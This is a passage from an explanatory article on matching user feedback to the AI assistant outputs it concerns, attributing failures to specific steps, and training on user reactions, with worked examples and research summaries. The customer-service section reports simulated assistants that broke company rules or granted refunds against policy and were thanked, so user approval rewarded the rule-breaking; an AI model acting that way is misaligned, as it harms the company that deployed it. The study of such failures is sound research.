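| "wrong date" | Booking | "14 June" | The luggage answer contains no date |
| "I said the 15th" | Booking | "14 June" | The original request gives the 15th |
| "that's not the baggage limit on my ticket" | Luggage answer | The stated limit | Only this answer gives a limit |
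| "wrong" | Abstain | None | The comment fits either output |

Bayes' rule can combine the comment with its timing. Suppose one in ten complaints about a booking uses the words "wrong date", compared with one in a thousand complaints about a luggage answer. With the time-based shares as the starting point, the odds in favour of the booking are 0.18 × 0.1 to 0.82 × 0.001, or about 22 to 1, which gives a 96% probability that the booking is the target. The bare comment "wrong" is about equally likely for either output, so it leaves the shares at 82% for the luggage answer and 18% for the booking.

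When the matcher should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong match does. If a correct match does 1 unit of good and a wrong match does c units of harm, matching is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). If a wrong match does four times as much harm as a correct match does good, the threshold is 80%, and the probability of matching the comment "wrong date" correctly is well above that.

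The comment "wrong" would clear it too, but for the luggage answer. The 82% comes from an assumed curve that nobody has checked against real complaints. Before using such a number as a probability, the company has to take complaints where it knows which output was meant and check whether those with an 82% share concern the output in question about 82% of the time.

Comments as short as "wrong" are common enough to matter, and *Feedback by Design* helps explain why. It reports half-hour interviews with 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used conversational assistants for complex tasks. Errors were difficult to explain, and people often didn't want to make the effort. Eight described repeating or rephrasing the request instead, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Some of the inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

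Matching is also harder when feedback refers to an earlier instruction. One interview participant would tell the assistant, "No, I want you to do what I said earlier." Here the faulty output is probably the latest one, but the instruction it broke is in an older message from the user. A matcher that returns only the output leaves out the information needed to correct it, so the record needs a second field for the broken instruction.

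Five participants said they sometimes restart the conversation. The first message of the new chat is a reaction to the old one, but a program that searches only the current conversation will treat it as a new request. The company could compare the first message with the same user's recent conversations, although a user who returns to a topic out of interest may also send a message that resembles an earlier one. Other participants switched to a competitor's model or finished the task themselves, which may leave the company nothing to match.

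Sometimes a problem builds up over several turns. Ten of the 16 participants pointed to loss of context, in which the assistant gradually drifts from the original goal. If each answer strays a little further than the last, a matcher that must choose one output will choose somewhat arbitrarily. Letting it return a range of turns would be better.

A matcher's value depends on how often users complain about earlier outputs. *Feedback by Design* describes participants' feedback as mostly "local to the most recent turn" but gives no count. If that holds generally, the simplest rule, which matches feedback to the latest turn, is usually right in ordinary chats. Assistants that book flights or edit files may get more complaints about earlier work because users see the results later.

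Whether a matcher beats the simplest rule depends on the share of comments that concern an earlier output. In a made-up case with 1,000 comments, suppose a right label earns one point and a wrong label loses four. A matcher that labels 700 comments and gets 630 right scores 630 − 280 = 350. The simplest rule assigns all 1,000 comments to the latest output. If 10% of them concern an earlier output, it scores 900 − 400 = 500. If 40% do, it scores 600 − 1,600 = −1,000. The matcher is the better choice when the share exceeds 13%, as long as its accuracy stays the same.

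A company can estimate the share by asking a random sample of users, right after a thumbs-down, which output they meant. Their answers would also test the matcher better than agreement with another model would. Hao and colleagues tried replacing their keyword list with a small language model, which agreed with larger models on 83–92% of cases. That result is encouraging for judging whether a user sounds satisfied, but the larger models could share the small model's misreadings, and the task didn't include finding an earlier output.

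### Edits and highlighted passages

An edit marks the faulty passage even if the user doesn't explain it. Suppose the assistant also drafts an email telling the hotel that the user arrives on 14 June, and the user changes "14" to "15" before sending it. Comparing the draft with the sent email identifies the output, the faulty passage and the correction. The nearest equivalent for the flight would be a change notice from the airline with the ticket number and the new date. The user cancelled instead, so the cancellation notice identifies the booking but not what was wrong with it.

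When several outputs contribute to the same document, the company has to track which output each part came from. Suppose one output adds ten lines of code and a second replaces lines 3 to 5. If the user then changes line 4, the edit concerns the second output. Version-control tools already keep this kind of history for human programmers, and a coding assistant can store an output identifier with each line in the same way.

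An edit shows exactly where the user changed the output, but often not why. A user might replace "14" with "15" because the assistant made a mistake or because the user's plans changed, and only the original request shows which. One mistake can also lead to many edits. If a user renames a badly named variable in twelve places, a program that counts changed lines will record twelve errors instead of one. The edited line may also have been correct, if the user changed it to work around a fault elsewhere in the code.

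When users don't edit the text themselves, the company can let them highlight the passage they mean. *Feedback by Design* describes FeedbackGPT, a version of ChatGPT in which users mark passages in green or red and attach comments. The system sends each comment to the model with the marked passage. Among other aids, it has a panel where the model asks questions to help users make vague feedback more specific.

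Twenty people each completed one writing task with ordinary ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers then coded every message that contained feedback.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that refers to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% |
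| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clear wording could easily be due to chance, and participants still wrote messages such as "Need one more version". The other three differences were statistically significant. Participants credited the highlights in particular, and one liked being able to "point to the specific part that's wrong". But participants had all the aids at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the highlights contributed.

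More specific feedback also took more effort. Participants rated their productivity and the quality of the finished text about the same with both systems, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. All 20 had volunteered for an hour-long study and needed several rounds of feedback to finish the task, so they were more likely to mark up a reply than someone who wants a quick answer about luggage.

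### Asking the user

When a comment doesn't make clear which output it refers to, the assistant can ask. At 10:06 it could reply, "Is the travel date on your ticket wrong?", or offer two buttons, one for the booking and one for the luggage answer. A single tap would fill in the missing field. It would also let the assistant offer to change the flight immediately, instead of leaving the user with the wrong ticket for three days. The chance to get the flight changed gives the user a reason to answer, which a later survey wouldn't.

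Some of the people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* would probably welcome this. Several complained that assistants carry out requests without asking for clarification, and one inexperienced user had given no feedback because ChatGPT "never asked me to". But one interviewee stopped giving feedback if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task that wasn't working after 15 to 20 minutes. Users are therefore likely to have little patience for questions from an assistant that has just made a mistake.

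That is a reason to ask users mainly when the matcher abstains and the outcome matters, as it does with a paid booking. In the made-up case above, the matcher abstained on 300 comments. If 40% of those users answered a question, the company would gain 120 matches. The company should also ask about a few of the comments that the matcher did match, because its confident mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed.

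### What theory says about rewards of unknown origin

Mathematicians have used bandit problems to study how much a learner loses when it can't tell which choice produced a reward. In these problems, the learner repeatedly picks one of K options and receives a reward only for the option it picked. They again measure the loss as regret, here totaled over T rounds. When rewards are immediate, the best methods keep the worst-case regret to roughly √(KT), ignoring constants and logarithms.

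If rewards arrive late but labelled with their source, the delay adds a fixed amount to the learner's total loss, about K times the average delay. With 10 options (K), a million rounds (T) and an average delay of 100 rounds, √(KT) is about 3,200 and the delay adds about 1,000. After four million rounds, √(KT) has doubled but the delay still adds about 1,000. Delay alone therefore accounts for a shrinking share of the loss as the learner gains experience.

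In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied a learner whose rewards arrive without labels. In each round, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive, with no indication of which earlier choices produced them. They proved that a learner that knows the average delay can still achieve nearly the same regret as with labelled rewards, with the delay term growing by a factor of log T. This extra factor disappears if the learner also knows a maximum delay that isn't too long.

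Their algorithm rarely switches options. It picks one option many times in a row, so that most of the rewards arriving during the run belong to that option. After a run of each option, it compares their average rewards and drops any option that falls short of the best by more than a set tolerance. It then halves the tolerance and repeats with longer runs. Before each repeat, it picks one of the surviving options for a while and ignores the rewards, so that late rewards from earlier runs don't distort the next comparison.

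Garg and Akash (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback*, give a simple bound on the remaining error. Each reward is worth at most 1 in total and can arrive in pieces over up to d rounds. At the start of a run, some of the previous option's rewards are still arriving, and at the end, some of the current option's rewards are still missing. These two errors partly offset each other, and the average reward measured over a run of k rounds is off by at most d/k. If rewards take up to 100 rounds to arrive, the error is at most 0.1 for a run of 1,000 rounds and at most 0.01 for a run of 10,000.

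The result assumes that each option's average reward stays fixed. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2022), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, instead let losses change arbitrarily from round to round. With K options, T rounds and a delay of d rounds, the best possible regret is about √((d + K)T) if losses are labelled. It rises to about √((d + 1)KT) if the learner sees only combined losses, each of which may also be spread over several rounds. For 10 options, a million rounds and a delay of 100, the two values are about 10,500 and 31,800, so not knowing the source roughly triples the regret.

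An assistant fits the favourable case poorly. Instead of choosing from a short list of options, it can word an answer in countless ways, and each request calls for a different answer. It can't give the same output thousands of times in a row to learn how users like it. The averages also change as users bring new kinds of request, and Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves. Pike-Burke and colleagues also assume that delays follow the same distribution for every option, but users probably take longer to notice a wrong travel date than a wrong baggage limit.

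The algorithm must also be able to choose what happens next. A company that trains on last month's log can't do this, and Pike-Burke and colleagues write that identifying the source of the rewards would be "hopeless in a passive learning setting" without further information. For an assistant, that information has to come from identifiers, the user's words and what was on the screen.

The nearest practical use is for reactions that arrive without any identifier, such as the daily number of calls to a support line. A company could treat two versions of its assistant as the options and run each for several weeks, so that most calls in a period concern the version then in use. Holidays and price changes would still distort the comparison. Even a clear result would only show which version causes more calls, and the booking made at 10:02 would still have no label.

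## Finding which part or step caused the error

Even after the company matches the 10:06 complaint to the booking, it doesn't know which step went wrong. Penalizing the whole sequence would also penalize the correct steps.

Retraining may also be the wrong fix. If the assistant searched its memory of the user and found a misleading note, the search will return the same note next time, even after retraining.

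### One complaint about three models

Falke and Lehnen (2021), of Amazon's Alexa group, reported an early direct test in *Feedback Attribution for Counterfactual Bandit Learning in Multi-Domain Spoken Language Understanding*. They studied a voice assistant that interprets each request with three kinds of model. The first picks the domain, such as alarms or reminders. The second picks the intent within that domain, such as setting a reminder, and the third labels the slots, the words that supply details such as a date. A user who says "no" to a wrong result doesn't identify which model failed.

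Falke and Lehnen simulated the feedback in their experiment. They took two public collections of labelled requests, SNIPS and TOP, and trained the models on 5% of each with ordinary supervised learning. The models then interpreted the remaining requests, and a program gave +1 if every label matched the true one and −1 otherwise. This feedback was never late or wrong, so the experiment tested only attribution.

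On SNIPS, the assistant initially got every label right for 57.9% of the test requests, a measure called semantic accuracy. Training all the models on the overall feedback lowered this to 49.6% and cut the domain model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 76.7%. Before training, about 42% of the test requests had an error somewhere, but only 2.5% had the wrong domain. At those rates, about 94% of the domain model's penalties are for correct choices.

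Falke and Lehnen tried two ways of dividing the blame. The first uses propensities, the probabilities the models gave to their own choices. If these are p_D for the domain, p_I for the intent and p_S for the slots (averaged over the words), each model c receives this share of the negative feedback:

share of c = (1 − p_c) / (3 − p_D − p_I − p_S)

If the domain, intent and slot models give their choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, their doubts are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. These add up to 0.7, so the models get 14%, 57% and 29% of the blame. This split makes sense if the least certain model is usually the one at fault. But if the slot model is wrong and gives its labels a probability of 0.99, its share drops to 2%, and the other two models take 98% of the penalty even though their choices were right. The rule also gives part of any penalty to every model that was less than certain, even if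 its choice was right.

The second rule is advantage-based. It uses another model, f, trained on the log to predict the feedback for any combination of domain, intent and slots. To judge the domain, it swaps in each possible domain y′ while leaving the intent and slots alone:

reward for the domain = f(chosen domain) − Σ w(y′)·f(y′)

The weights w add up to 1, so the second term is an average over the domains. Suppose the assistant chose reminders, and f predicts −0.6 for that choice but −0.9 for alarms and for weather. With equal weights the average is −0.8, so the domain model gets a small positive reward of −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, although the output as a whole failed. If all three predictions were the same, it would get zero. The same calculation works for the intent and for the slot label of each word.

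The table gives semantic accuracy on SNIPS, averaged over ten runs. In the last column, the log contains five predictions per request, sampled according to the models' probabilities, instead of only the most probable one.

| Use of the feedback | Top prediction | Five sampled predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before learning) | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| All blame to every part | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| Propensity-based shares | 75.4% | 79.0% |
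| Advantage-based, equal weights | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Positive feedback only | 78.1% | 82.5% |
| Perfect attribution | 89.1% | 94.5% |

The propensity figures make the rule look better than it is. In that version, the intent and slot models learned only from positive feedback. When they also learned from their shares of the blame, accuracy with the top prediction was 69.9%.

Discarding the negative feedback worked about as well as the best attribution rule. That result depends on the simulated user being perfect, because a +1 from that user proves that every part was right. A real log would include positive feedback on wrong outputs, such as "Perfect, thanks." after the wrong booking.

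Sampling helped because an assistant that always gives its top prediction produces no evidence of how the alternatives would have done, which leaves the predictor f little to learn from. Even with sampling, the domain matched the top prediction 98.5% of the time and the slots 92.8%, so the log still contained few alternatives. On TOP, the advantage-based rule matched positive feedback alone, with both at about 89.5%. On SNIPS, the gap to perfect attribution remained 12 points.

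### Attribution on live traffic

In *Self-Healing Through Error Detection, Attribution, and Retraining*, MacLaughlin, Rumshisky and colleagues tried to correct Alexa's domain models using real conversations. One model picked out exchanges that had probably gone wrong from the user's point of view. Hand-written filters then removed requests that a fixed rule had handled, since retraining a model can't correct a rule. A second model predicted whether the domain model had caused the failure.

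They kept only the cases in which this second model was very confident. About 85% of the cases it flagged were real domain errors, but these were only about 16% of all the real domain errors. Out of 1,000 such errors, the company would find 160 and wrongly flag 28 other cases. This works well for a company with plenty of traffic, because it can wait for more clear cases.

Adding the cases to the training data improved the domain models in six of nine domains. The gain was statistically significant in five of them, averaging 3.1% on F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Adding the same number of failures without the attribution step made most of the models worse. For general media, F1 fell by 21.9% without attribution and by 6.3% with it. Attribution was weaker in the three domains where the full method made the models worse, so a company could check the accuracy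 of attribution in each domain before training on its results.

### Comparing the chance of success before and after a step

In an assistant built on a language model, one model may take dozens of steps, and it is useful to know which one went wrong. A company could have another model read the log and identify that step, but its answer is hard to check. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that the best accuracy on one 2025 benchmark is about 14%. A high score can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step is right 88% of the time on one set of test cases and 96% on another.

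Suppose the flight log records that the assistant searched its memory, found a note that reads "fly out the day before", chose 14 June, filled in the airline's form and wrote the confirmation. The user had left the note for an earlier conference trip, and it was unrelated to this one. According to the feedback record, version A books the wrong day with probability 0.30 in this situation. Suppose the probability would be 0.01 without the note.

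The chance of a correct booking was therefore 99% before the memory search, 70% after it and zero once the assistant had chosen the 14th. A company can estimate these chances by letting the assistant finish the task many times from each point. Fifty attempts from each of five points would take 250 runs for one complaint.

The largest drop, 70 points, comes when the assistant chooses the date. The note accounts for only 29 points, although it made the mistake 30 times as likely. A company that looks for the largest drop will blame the assistant's choice and may never inspect the memory.

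For tasks with a known answer, another version needs much less compute. After each step, the company measures how much the model's probability for the right answer has changed. The IGPO method rewards search steps this way. Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026) report in *LOTAPO* that IGPO added 5 seconds to training steps that otherwise took 191.

But some evidence becomes useful only later. In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, the model had to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*. A search found a passage about Sam-I-Am, who keeps pressing the dish on another character. At first the passage made the right answer less probable, by a factor of about 6 per token (a token is a word or part of one). The model later worked out which of the two characters drives the story and answered correctly, but the before-and-after comparison had already penalised the search that found the evidence.

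### Removing a step from the finished run

LOTAPO, Zhu and colleagues' own method, waits until the run is over. It replaces one search and its results with a fixed placeholder, leaves all the other searches in place, and measures the change in support for the right answer:

Δₜ = S(complete run) − S(run without search t)

S is the average log-probability of the right answer's tokens, calculated before the model writes its final answer. A positive Δₜ means the search helped. For the Sam-I-Am search, Δₜ was +1.56, so removing the passage would have made the right answer about five times less probable per token.

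Training combines these values with a reward for the final answer. LOTAPO puts them on a common scale by comparing each search's value with the average for all searches in five attempts at the same question. This can give a useless search a good score just because the others were worse. In one case, a search with no effect received +0.55. LOTAPO therefore discards any score whose sign doesn't match the original Δₜ.

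Zhu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model on 80,000 questions, allowed it up to three searches per question, and tested it on seven collections of questions. With LOTAPO, its answers exactly matched the reference 32.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.3% for IGPO and 26.3% for the best method that rewarded only the final answer. Without the sign rule, LOTAPO reached 28.5%, so removing steps from the finished run did not by itself produce most of the gain. Adding the sign rule to IGPO raised its score only to 28.2%.

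The method took 198 seconds per training step, only 2 more than IGPO. It adds little computing time because it scores text that already exists, but this also limits what it can find. If the company deletes the note from the flight log, a later line where the assistant settles on 14 June remains, and the model will still use the 14th. Two searches that found the same fact will both look useless, because deleting either leaves the other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model such interactions and that it needs the right answer. For the flight, the company could take "15 June" from the original request, but many complaints concern tasks with no single right answer.

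### Replaying the booking with one part changed

In a replay, the company restores the assistant to an earlier point in the run, changes one thing and lets it continue. Unlike deleting part of a finished log, this shows what the assistant would have done next. In an example with invented results, the company restores version A as it stood at 10:02, connects it to a simulated airline and runs each condition 100 times.

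| Change | Bookings for the wrong day |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Form-filling tool replaced by one known to work | 29 |
| Note removed from the search results | 1 |
| Date set to 15 June before the form | 0 |

The tool is not the problem. Two of the changes prevent the error, but setting the date by hand only corrects this one case, and the next user with a similar note will still get the wrong flight. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) make the same distinction between a point where an intervention works and the earliest cause of a failure. To find the cause, the company should look for the first part that received correct information and passed on something wrong or misleading, which here is the memory search.

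Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used replays of this kind in *MemDoctor* to test an assistant that answers questions about earlier conversations. They replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct one and checked whether the final answer became right. They traced 394 of 467 failures to a stage this way. Of those, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing the memory and 10% in updating it. Only the remaining 38% began when the model wrote its answer, although every failure became visible there.

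The unchanged runs in the table are essential because version A gets the date right 70% of the time even with the note, so five correct bookings in a row would occur 17% of the time if the change did nothing. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test, in which a step counts as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. With five harmless replacements before the date is chosen, the flight would pass that test 99.8% of the time.

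Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the logs of 62 failed tasks in a simulated shop's back office and asked each model to replace one action per log. The original assistant then continued five times from the replacement and five times from the original action. The model's score was the difference between the two success rates. The best model scored 51 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Forcing one strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17 points, so this shortcut does badly on their measure even though it does well on labelled test cases.

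Shah's method lets the same model redo a step without changing anything else. Redoing any step up to and including the choice of date would fix the flight error in about 70% of runs, because the assistant then chooses the date again. Early steps that had no influence on the error therefore look important. To avoid this, Shah picks the latest step at which trying again still makes a difference, which for the flight is the choice of date. The assistant committed to the mistake at that step, but trying again wouldn't reveal the misleading note, because the search would return it every time.

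Some errors happen only when two faults occur together. The note might do no harm if the assistant's instructions told it to repeat the date before paying. Fixing either the note or the instructions would then prevent the error, so each would seem fully responsible. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, which averages each step's effect over many combinations of the other steps. In an artificial test with two equally responsible steps, this method gave them values of 0.44 and 0.45. It takes many more runs, however, and a company that only wants to stop the error can skip it and make whichever repair is easier.

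### When a replay differs from the original run

Explaining one complaint with the four conditions above takes 400 bookings, so a company would keep replays for serious errors or for a sample of common ones. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that takes less work. It keeps everything before a decision fixed, edits only the text the model sees at that point and compares the sampled decisions. For the flight, the company could ask the model for the date 100 times with the note and 100 times without it, without filling in any forms.

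A replay must not buy real tickets, so Shah's method leaves out tools with real side effects. Recorded responses only partly solve the problem, because the log contains the airline's reply to a booking for the 14th but not to one for the 15th. The company therefore needs a simulated airline that can respond to both.

The restored assistant may also differ from the original in ways that the usual checks miss. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored exact copies and ran them using a fixed procedure and no language model. The copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of them when it was 20%. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies wouldn't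 have exposed the problem. The saved state lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. When they restored that too, all 24 runs matched.

The final result was the same in every case because the procedure retried failed calls until they worked. An assistant that gives up after one failure might have produced a different result. Exact repetition may also be impossible with a model that another company hosts. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such service, none of four comparable replies matched, while a model on their own system reproduced all 34. That is a tiny sample, but a company that uses a hosted model should compare error rates over many runs, as in the flight table, rather than rely on a single matched pair.

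Changing a memory can also disturb an answer for reasons unrelated to the facts in it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by reordering the sentences of a record without changing its content. Answers went wrong in 2% of these cases, compared with 45% when they inserted a false value. In another test, adding two irrelevant but similar records to the search results made no difference. So the flight company shouldn't assume that the note caused the error just because it was irrelevant and appeared in the log.

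### Repairing the part or retraining the model

Once the company knows that the note caused the error, it can link the note to the conference trip so that later searches leave it out. It could instead train the model to choose 15 June when it sees both the request and the note. That might fix this booking, but the model could learn to ignore such notes in general, including those from users who want to fly out the day before. The memory search would also keep returning notes about the wrong trip.

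A false memory can affect later answers as well as the current one. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into 144 constructed conversations and compared two repairs. An error could persist because the assistant had stored it or because the user's next question was based on it. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the question removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%. Telling the user about a mistake is therefore not a substitute for correcting the memory.

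Errors in memory are also easy to blame on the model. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the assistant quoted the altered record in 97% of the wrong answers caused by false values. When an assistant was told that its answer was wrong and asked to diagnose the error, it mostly blamed the answering stage because the record seemed to support the answer. When every copy of a memory contains the same false value, the company needs evidence from outside the memory, such as the user's original message or the airline's ticket.

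Automatic repair can also make correct answers wrong. Jiang and colleagues let a small model diagnose and repair its answers without knowing which were wrong. It corrected 94 of 467 errors but spoiled 44 of 1,244 correct answers, so accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 75.6%. Repairing only the answers that users report could reduce this damage. Diagnosis would still matter, since *Doctor-RAG* (2026) found that repairs succeeded more often when the diagnosis was right. It also found retrieval errors harder to repair than reasoning errors, because the system has to find the missing evidence before it can answer again.

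Retraining makes sense when the model had the right information and still made the mistake. If the wrong bookings had continued at the same rate after the company removed the note, and the form and tools had worked, the company could have trained the model on its choice of date. The penalty should then apply only to the words that set the date. But here the note caused the error, so the company should correct the memory and not penalize the booking. The company should still remove the +1 that the booking received for "Perfect, thanks."

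## Reactions given before the user knows the result

Some reactions arrive promptly, concern the right output and still mislead, as "Perfect, thanks." did after the flight booking.

A user's thanks can mean three things after an assistant tries to book a flight. A user who has opened the ticket and found the right date may write "Perfect, thanks", which is an informed judgement. A user who has noticed that the booking failed may write "Thanks for trying, I'll book it myself", which is only polite. The user in the flight example had seen only the confirmation message, so the thanks were sincere but uninformed.

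A company can distinguish politeness from approval by reading the user's words carefully. To tell whether the approval was informed, it also needs the part of the feedback record that shows what the user could see, because informed and uninformed users may write exactly the same message.

### Who chooses the lessons

Kongsilp studied both problems by retraining small models every night in 127 simulated runs, most lasting two weeks and some up to a year. In the shopping runs, the model had up to 15 steps to find and buy what the simulated shopper asked for. Its test score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched the requests in 50 other tasks.

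The first experiment compared four judges, each with a different way of choosing the lessons, against a model that never trained. One judge used a fixed rule with access to the type of reaction the simulated shopper had chosen, so it never misread a reaction.

| Judge | Basis for the decision | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| User's verdict, read without error | The kind of reaction the shopper chose | 42 |
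| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus the reaction | 23 |
| No training | None | 14 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly at first. After a week, their runs averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 every run scored lower than it had on day 7. When the test with the user's words was extended to a year, the average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A model trained on true outcomes over the same year ended at 61.

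The error-free rule for reading users accepted at most seven lessons per run, and none came from a failed attempt. Three of its five runs reached 54 to 61, and the other two stayed at 14 and 19.

A few lessons could have such a large effect because the model had one simple thing to learn. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before, so it had mostly learned to finish the purchase. The models that collapsed had learned not to complete purchases, and bought something in only 4% of tasks. An assistant that already completes its tasks would probably gain and lose less from this training.

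### Politeness mistaken for approval

Kongsilp then built a separate model to read the user's reactions. This reaction reader receives the request, what the user did next and the user's words, but never the result. It rates the attempt as exactly right, acceptable, in need of adjustment or wrong, or it abstains. Only attempts in the top two categories become lessons. Its weights stay fixed during a run, so nightly training can't make its ratings more lenient.

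The reader went through three versions, each meant to fix a weakness in the one before.

| Reader | How it learned or decides | Simulated shopper | Scores of the five runs on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Existing satisfaction labels, mostly on real chat messages | One fixed sentence per outcome | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
| Version 2 | Labels from a larger model, with added examples of sarcasm and polite unhappiness | Varied, often polite | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
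| Version 3 | Asks first whether the reaction is a clear verdict | Varied, often polite | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

Version 2 failed when shoppers gave up politely. In one task the shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave the attempt the top rating with 0.92 confidence, and the attempt became a lesson. All three runs that collapsed had learned from such failures on their first night.

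In version 3, the reader first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, if it is, judges how good the result was. The reader abstains on thanks for the effort, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and silence, because none of these is a clear verdict.

Kongsilp tested both versions on the same 589 recorded give-ups and polite complaints. Version 2 misclassified 93 of them (15.8%) as success, and version 3 misclassified 6 (1.0%). But version 3 missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances such as "ok, thanks", compared with 70% for version 2.

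This test wasn't fully independent, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because the guide for labelling version 3's training data included an example almost identical to the reply about the loafers. Using a larger model may not solve the problem either. The 32-billion-weight model that supplied the labels had also generated some of the training reactions, and it labelled about half of its own polite complaints and sarcastic remarks as approval.

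For two weeks, four of the five runs with version 3 scored nearly as well as runs with true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on its first night. When Kongsilp extended the runs to 60 days, the other four declined to between 9 and 22, while the runs with true outcomes stayed at about 62.

In the runs whose gains faded, still only 2% to 10% of lessons came from failed attempts. But these runs received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs with true outcomes, because the reader accepted only 10% to 13% of their successful attempts. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause of the fading, although runs with version 1 kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, but nobody has done so yet.

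### How a cautious reader still accepts bad lessons

Abstaining reduces the number of bad lessons, but how many remain depends on how often users really approve. Suppose a reader accepts 44% of real approvals and 3% of everything else, roughly what version 3 achieved on reactions kept out of its training, with the larger model's labels as the standard. Let q be the share of reactions that are real approvals. The share of wrong lessons is then:

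0.03·(1 − q) / (0.44·q + 0.03·(1 − q))

Here are the results for 10,000 reactions.

| Real approvals | Accepted correctly | Accepted wrongly | Wrong lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3,520 | 60 | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 880 | 240 | 21% |
| 500 | 220 | 285 | 56% |

Only the users' reactions differ between rows, and the reader stays the same, so a company can't assume that the precision it measured in one product will hold in another where people approve less often. Precision can also fall over time for a single assistant. If a bad update causes more failures, users have less to approve of, and a larger share of the next lessons will be wrong.

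Real approval may be even rarer. At the 1.25% rate of praise that Jin and colleagues found, 84% of the lessons would be wrong. That figure is probably too high, because users also approve without praising, and a reader should find it easier to dismiss an unrelated new question than a polite complaint.

A stricter reader might accept 20% of real approvals and 0.5% of everything else. With 2,000 approvals, it would collect 400 good lessons and 40 bad ones, so 9% would be wrong instead of 21%, but the total would fall from 1,120 lessons to 440. For a company with millions of conversations, the lower error rate is worth the lost lessons. A model that learns from one person's reactions on a phone may be left with too few lessons, which Kongsilp suspects is why the fading runs faded.

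### Sincere thanks for a failed task

Even a system that recognises every approval correctly will learn the wrong lessons if users approve of failures. Kongsilp tested this in a customer-service simulation where Google's Gemini played customers who couldn't see the company's database.

Before any training, version 3 read the endings of 292 conversations and detected approval in 34. The task had failed in 20 of those 34. Version 3 had classified the customers' reactions correctly. They thanked the assistant after it had used the wrong payment method, broken a company rule or missed a detail, because nothing in the conversation revealed the mistake.

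Approval from the user was a sign of success in retail tasks but of failure in airline tasks. The reader found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, compared with 6% of successful airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. One likely reason is that some airline tasks required the assistant to refuse a request, and a customer who gets a refund against the rules will be happier than one who is correctly refused.

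Even in retail, where thanks are a useful signal, relying on them would be risky with a weak assistant. Suppose users give thanks after half of all successes and 6% of failures. If the assistant succeeds in 18% of tasks, 35% of the thanked attempts are failures. If it succeeds in only 5%, as the smaller model did, 70% are failures.

Kongsilp then trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on the accepted conversations for 30 days. With 80% of its training examples coming from failed tasks, the larger model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

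The smaller model's score also fell with true outcomes, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its scores fell in retail and in telecom, which it never practised. It did slightly better with the reaction reader, ending at 15%.

With only three runs per condition, the difference between the larger model's overall scores under the two judges could be due to chance. The airline result is clearer, since all three runs with true outcomes ended at 35% and the three with the reaction reader ended at 6%, 0% and 0%.

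### Whether failed lessons cause the collapse

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, Kongsilp found that those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly reversed.

Kongsilp warns that this correlation is partly circular. A collapsed model produces only failed attempts, so any lessons it receives afterwards must be failures. The runs with true outcomes also strengthen the correlation, because they had no failed lessons by design and all scored between 60 and 63. Without those runs, the correlation is −0.61. Among the models that judged themselves, the share of failed lessons predicted the final score only weakly.

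The first night gives better evidence because every model starts at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never received a lesson.

These experiments used simulated users, very small models and usually three to five runs per condition. Some of the difference between judges may come from retries, because the model tried again whenever any judge except the true outcome rejected a shopping attempt. An accepted second attempt became an extra training example and half of a preference pair. The runs also don't show how many failures a large company's assistant could tolerate in its training data when users had thanked it for them.

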